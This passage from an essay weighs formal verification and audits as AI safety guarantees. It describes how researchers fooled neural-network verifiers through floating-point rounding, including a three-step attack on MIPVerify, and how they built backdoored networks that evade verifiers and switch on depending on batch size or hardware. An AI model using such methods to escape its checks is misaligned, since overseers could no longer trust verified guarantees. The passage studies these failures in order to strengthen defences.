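Dickson also raises a problem that fits none of the three explanations. Even if a DNA machine comes with a valid proof, the buyer has to know that the machine on the bench has the same circuits and software as the one in the proof. Somebody using a chatbot over the internet can't inspect it at all. Ammann treats this as an open problem, and evaluators already face a simple form of it. According to Patel, vendors often supply a version number but can't connect it to the firmware they delivered for testing.

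Other critics give less detailed or less convincing arguments:

- Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, likes formal verification but thinks that many papers about it "substantially over-claim".
- Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, claims that even simplified forms of "semantic self-verification" are NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. Such results concern the worst case. Verifying a common type of neural network is NP-complete too, yet researchers manage it for small networks.
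- *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who worries that a proof might lose its relevance when physicists next revise their theories. The certified products suggest a more ordinary danger. The signals that betrayed the YubiKey and the Titan key followed from well-established physics that the chips' protections did not deal with adequately.

### What the proponents reply

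A proof system requires trust in very little code. Dalrymple and colleagues say that a few hundred human-written lines are enough to check a proof, however long it is and whoever wrote it. Anyone could run that code, while buyers of certified chips can't even read the laboratory's report. This would remove much of the doubt about whether evaluators were careful, but it wouldn't help anyone judge the specification or the world model.

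Defenders of formal world models answer critics by arguing that every safety method relies on beliefs about the world, and that a formal model at least makes those beliefs explicit, so regulators and the public could challenge them. But openness helps only if people read what developers publish, and the maker of the Athena card apparently missed or ignored a published warning.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system can seriously endanger humanity only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which would require a world predictable enough to model. This reply is weaker because an attacker needs to understand only one route to success, whereas a guarantee has to exclude all of them. Roche worked out a single operation in Infineon's library, but a guarantee for the chip would have had to cover every operation that handles a secret.

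Partial guarantees are the proponents' best answer. Even if the most ambitious plans fail, Dalrymple and colleagues think developers may be able to build switches that provably turn off AI hardware remotely, sensors that erase their keys when somebody tampers with them, and chips that work only in permitted places. Like the hardware of the Fort Fox data diode, an off switch could limit the damage when something more complicated fails, if somebody notices the danger in time and uses the switch.

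Finally, AI may make the work cheaper. ARIA expects that an AI system will find it much harder to get faulty code past a proof checker than past ordinary tests, because it has to prove the code correct for every case, not just the tested ones. Dickson accepts that AI will help with proofs but sees little sign that it will help with models of physics or biology. Ammann partly agrees about where the difficulty lies, writing that as machines produce more of the proofs, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people will need to examine carefully.

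AI might help with that too. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using it to propose specifications, criticise them, and find cases on which two candidates disagree. For RSA keys, one candidate might require only the correct form, while another also requires unpredictable primes. An AI system looking for a disagreement could describe a chip that gives every customer the same two primes. An evaluator who saw that example would know at once which specification to choose. A person or program would still have to propose the second candidate.

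### When verified neural networks failed

Researchers have been verifying small neural networks for years, so the proposals can be judged by more than analogy. They usually try to prove robustness, which for a network that classifies images means that no change to an image within a stated limit will alter its assigned class. Unlike "harm", this property can be specified precisely in a line or two of mathematics.

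The problem is that many verifiers model the network as if it computed with exact numbers, but computers round. In the 32-bit format that many networks use, a computer can't represent 2^24 + 1, so it calculates 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 as 0. In the 64-bit format the answer is 1. The order of operations can also matter, since 2^24 − 2^24 + 1 gives 1 in both formats.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used such errors against MIPVerify, a verifier that is supposed to either prove robustness or produce a counterexample. They trained one network on handwritten digits and another on small colour photographs, then attacked them in three steps:

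1. Darken an image until MIPVerify only just accepts it as robust.
2. Use MIPVerify itself to find the permitted change that brings the image closest to being misclassified.
3. Add tiny random changes, still within the limit, until the network running on a real computer gets the image wrong.

Researchers tested 32 images on each of two networks, using five ways of running the calculation, for a total of 320 cases. In 82 of them, they found an image that MIPVerify had ruled out. Photographs accounted for 66 of the 82. MIPVerify's results assumed exact arithmetic, but neither MIPVerify nor the computers running the networks used it.

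A second verifier, CROWN, was more conservative and certified none of the darkened digits as robust. Jia and Rinard obtained a false certification from it only by designing a network for the purpose. Their attack on MIPVerify also needed altered images, but *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports violations for unaltered test images.

Zombori and colleagues (2021) built a network with a backdoor, a hidden part that can change its behaviour, and designed it to cause numerical errors in the optimisation software that some verifiers rely on. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, later tested eight verifiers on this network. Three gave wrong verdicts, four detected the backdoor, and one stopped with an error. The wrong verdicts rested on the assumption that the optimisation software calculated accurately. This is the clearest counterpart to an evaluation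 weakness, because the mistake occurred in the verifier itself. A small proof checker could have caught it if the verifiers had been required to write out a proof in exact arithmetic.

Szász and colleagues then showed that a correct verifier isn't enough either. They added backdoors to a network that reads handwritten digits. Each backdoor performs a sum like those above and uses the result to detect where the network is running. The network classified 98.11% of test images correctly in its normal state and 0.11% with the backdoor active. The table gives one such network's accuracy with two software libraries, PyTorch and Flux, on ordinary processors (CPUs) and graphics processors (GPUs).

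| Library and processor | One image at a time | Ten images at a time |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, CPU | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| PyTorch, GPU | 0.11% | 98.11% |
| Flux, CPU | 98.11% | 0.11% |
| Flux, GPU | 0.11% | 98.11% |

The network's weights were the same every time, but a customer could make a reliable network useless by sending it ten images at once instead of one, because the computer then adds numbers in a different order.

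All the verifiers detected this backdoor, but they all missed another that reacted to the number format and worked as designed when the network ran. They also all missed one that only a few unusual orders of addition would activate. That result is more theoretical, since none of the eight combinations in the table activated the backdoor. The verifiers had correctly bounded the output of an ideal network with exact arithmetic, which differs from the network that customers run.

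These backdoors require an attacker who can design the network, so they don't show that honest developers' networks often fail this way. But Szász and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which changing the order of operations was enough to produce misleading inputs.

In terms of the proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues, most of these were failures of the world model. The specification was precise, but researchers incorrectly described the computer running the network, even though a computer is far easier to describe than a human body or an economy.

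The available remedies narrow the guarantee. Jia and Rinard suggest rounding every bound in the cautious direction, or restricting the network to a limited set of numbers so that rounding errors can't build up. They also want verifier developers to state which ways of running the network their results cover. Szász and colleagues think a practical verifier will have to assume a lot about the computer, ideally including the exact order of operations. A customer would then have to run the network in an approved configuration, much as a card maker has to follow the chip's manuals.

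Tegmark and Omohundro would avoid the problem by replacing neural networks with ordinary code. That works for addition, but *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* illustrates its limits with a physicist who can usually write a program to steer a rocket, but not one that reproduces how they recognise their own mother. If the same is true of AI systems, much of what makes them useful would have to stay in neural networks.

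### Audits of AI developers

Audits of AI developers are likely to come sooner than proofs that AI systems are safe. Two 2026 measures, Illinois's SB 315 and a White House accord, deal with such audits. Six technology companies signed the accord in September. It is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

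If developers choose and pay their auditors, those auditors will face the same commercial pressure as the laboratories that evaluate chips. A public body could choose the auditors instead. Drug approval, which Tegmark and Omohundro take as their model, relies on government-appointed experts.

The scope of an audit matters just as much. An auditor of internal controls can confirm that a company followed its own safety procedures, even if those procedures are poor or overlook a danger. Examining the model itself would reveal more, but the result would still depend on which tools, permissions and safeguards the auditor included. A developer could leave out the most dangerous combination of these and still truthfully advertise an audited model. Auditors could make this harder by publishing what they tested, what they left out and which attacks they tried.

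AI products also change far more often than chips. Patel lists products that contain AI components or are continuously updated among the open problems for the Common Criteria. A developer might retrain a model, rewrite its standing instructions or connect it to new tools soon after an audit. Requiring a full audit for every change would give developers a reason to delay safety fixes, but if no change required one, the original audit would soon describe a system that nobody uses. The rules therefore need to define which changes require a new examination, and somebody other than the developer should decide whether a change qualifies.

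A machine-checked guarantee would have its greatest advantage over an audit when a product changes. Once people had agreed on a specification and built the tools, a computer could cheaply check the proof for each new version, and the hardware that Tegmark and Omohundro describe would not run a version without a proof. The developer would still need to find a new proof whenever the model changed, and nobody yet knows how to find the first one for a large neural network.
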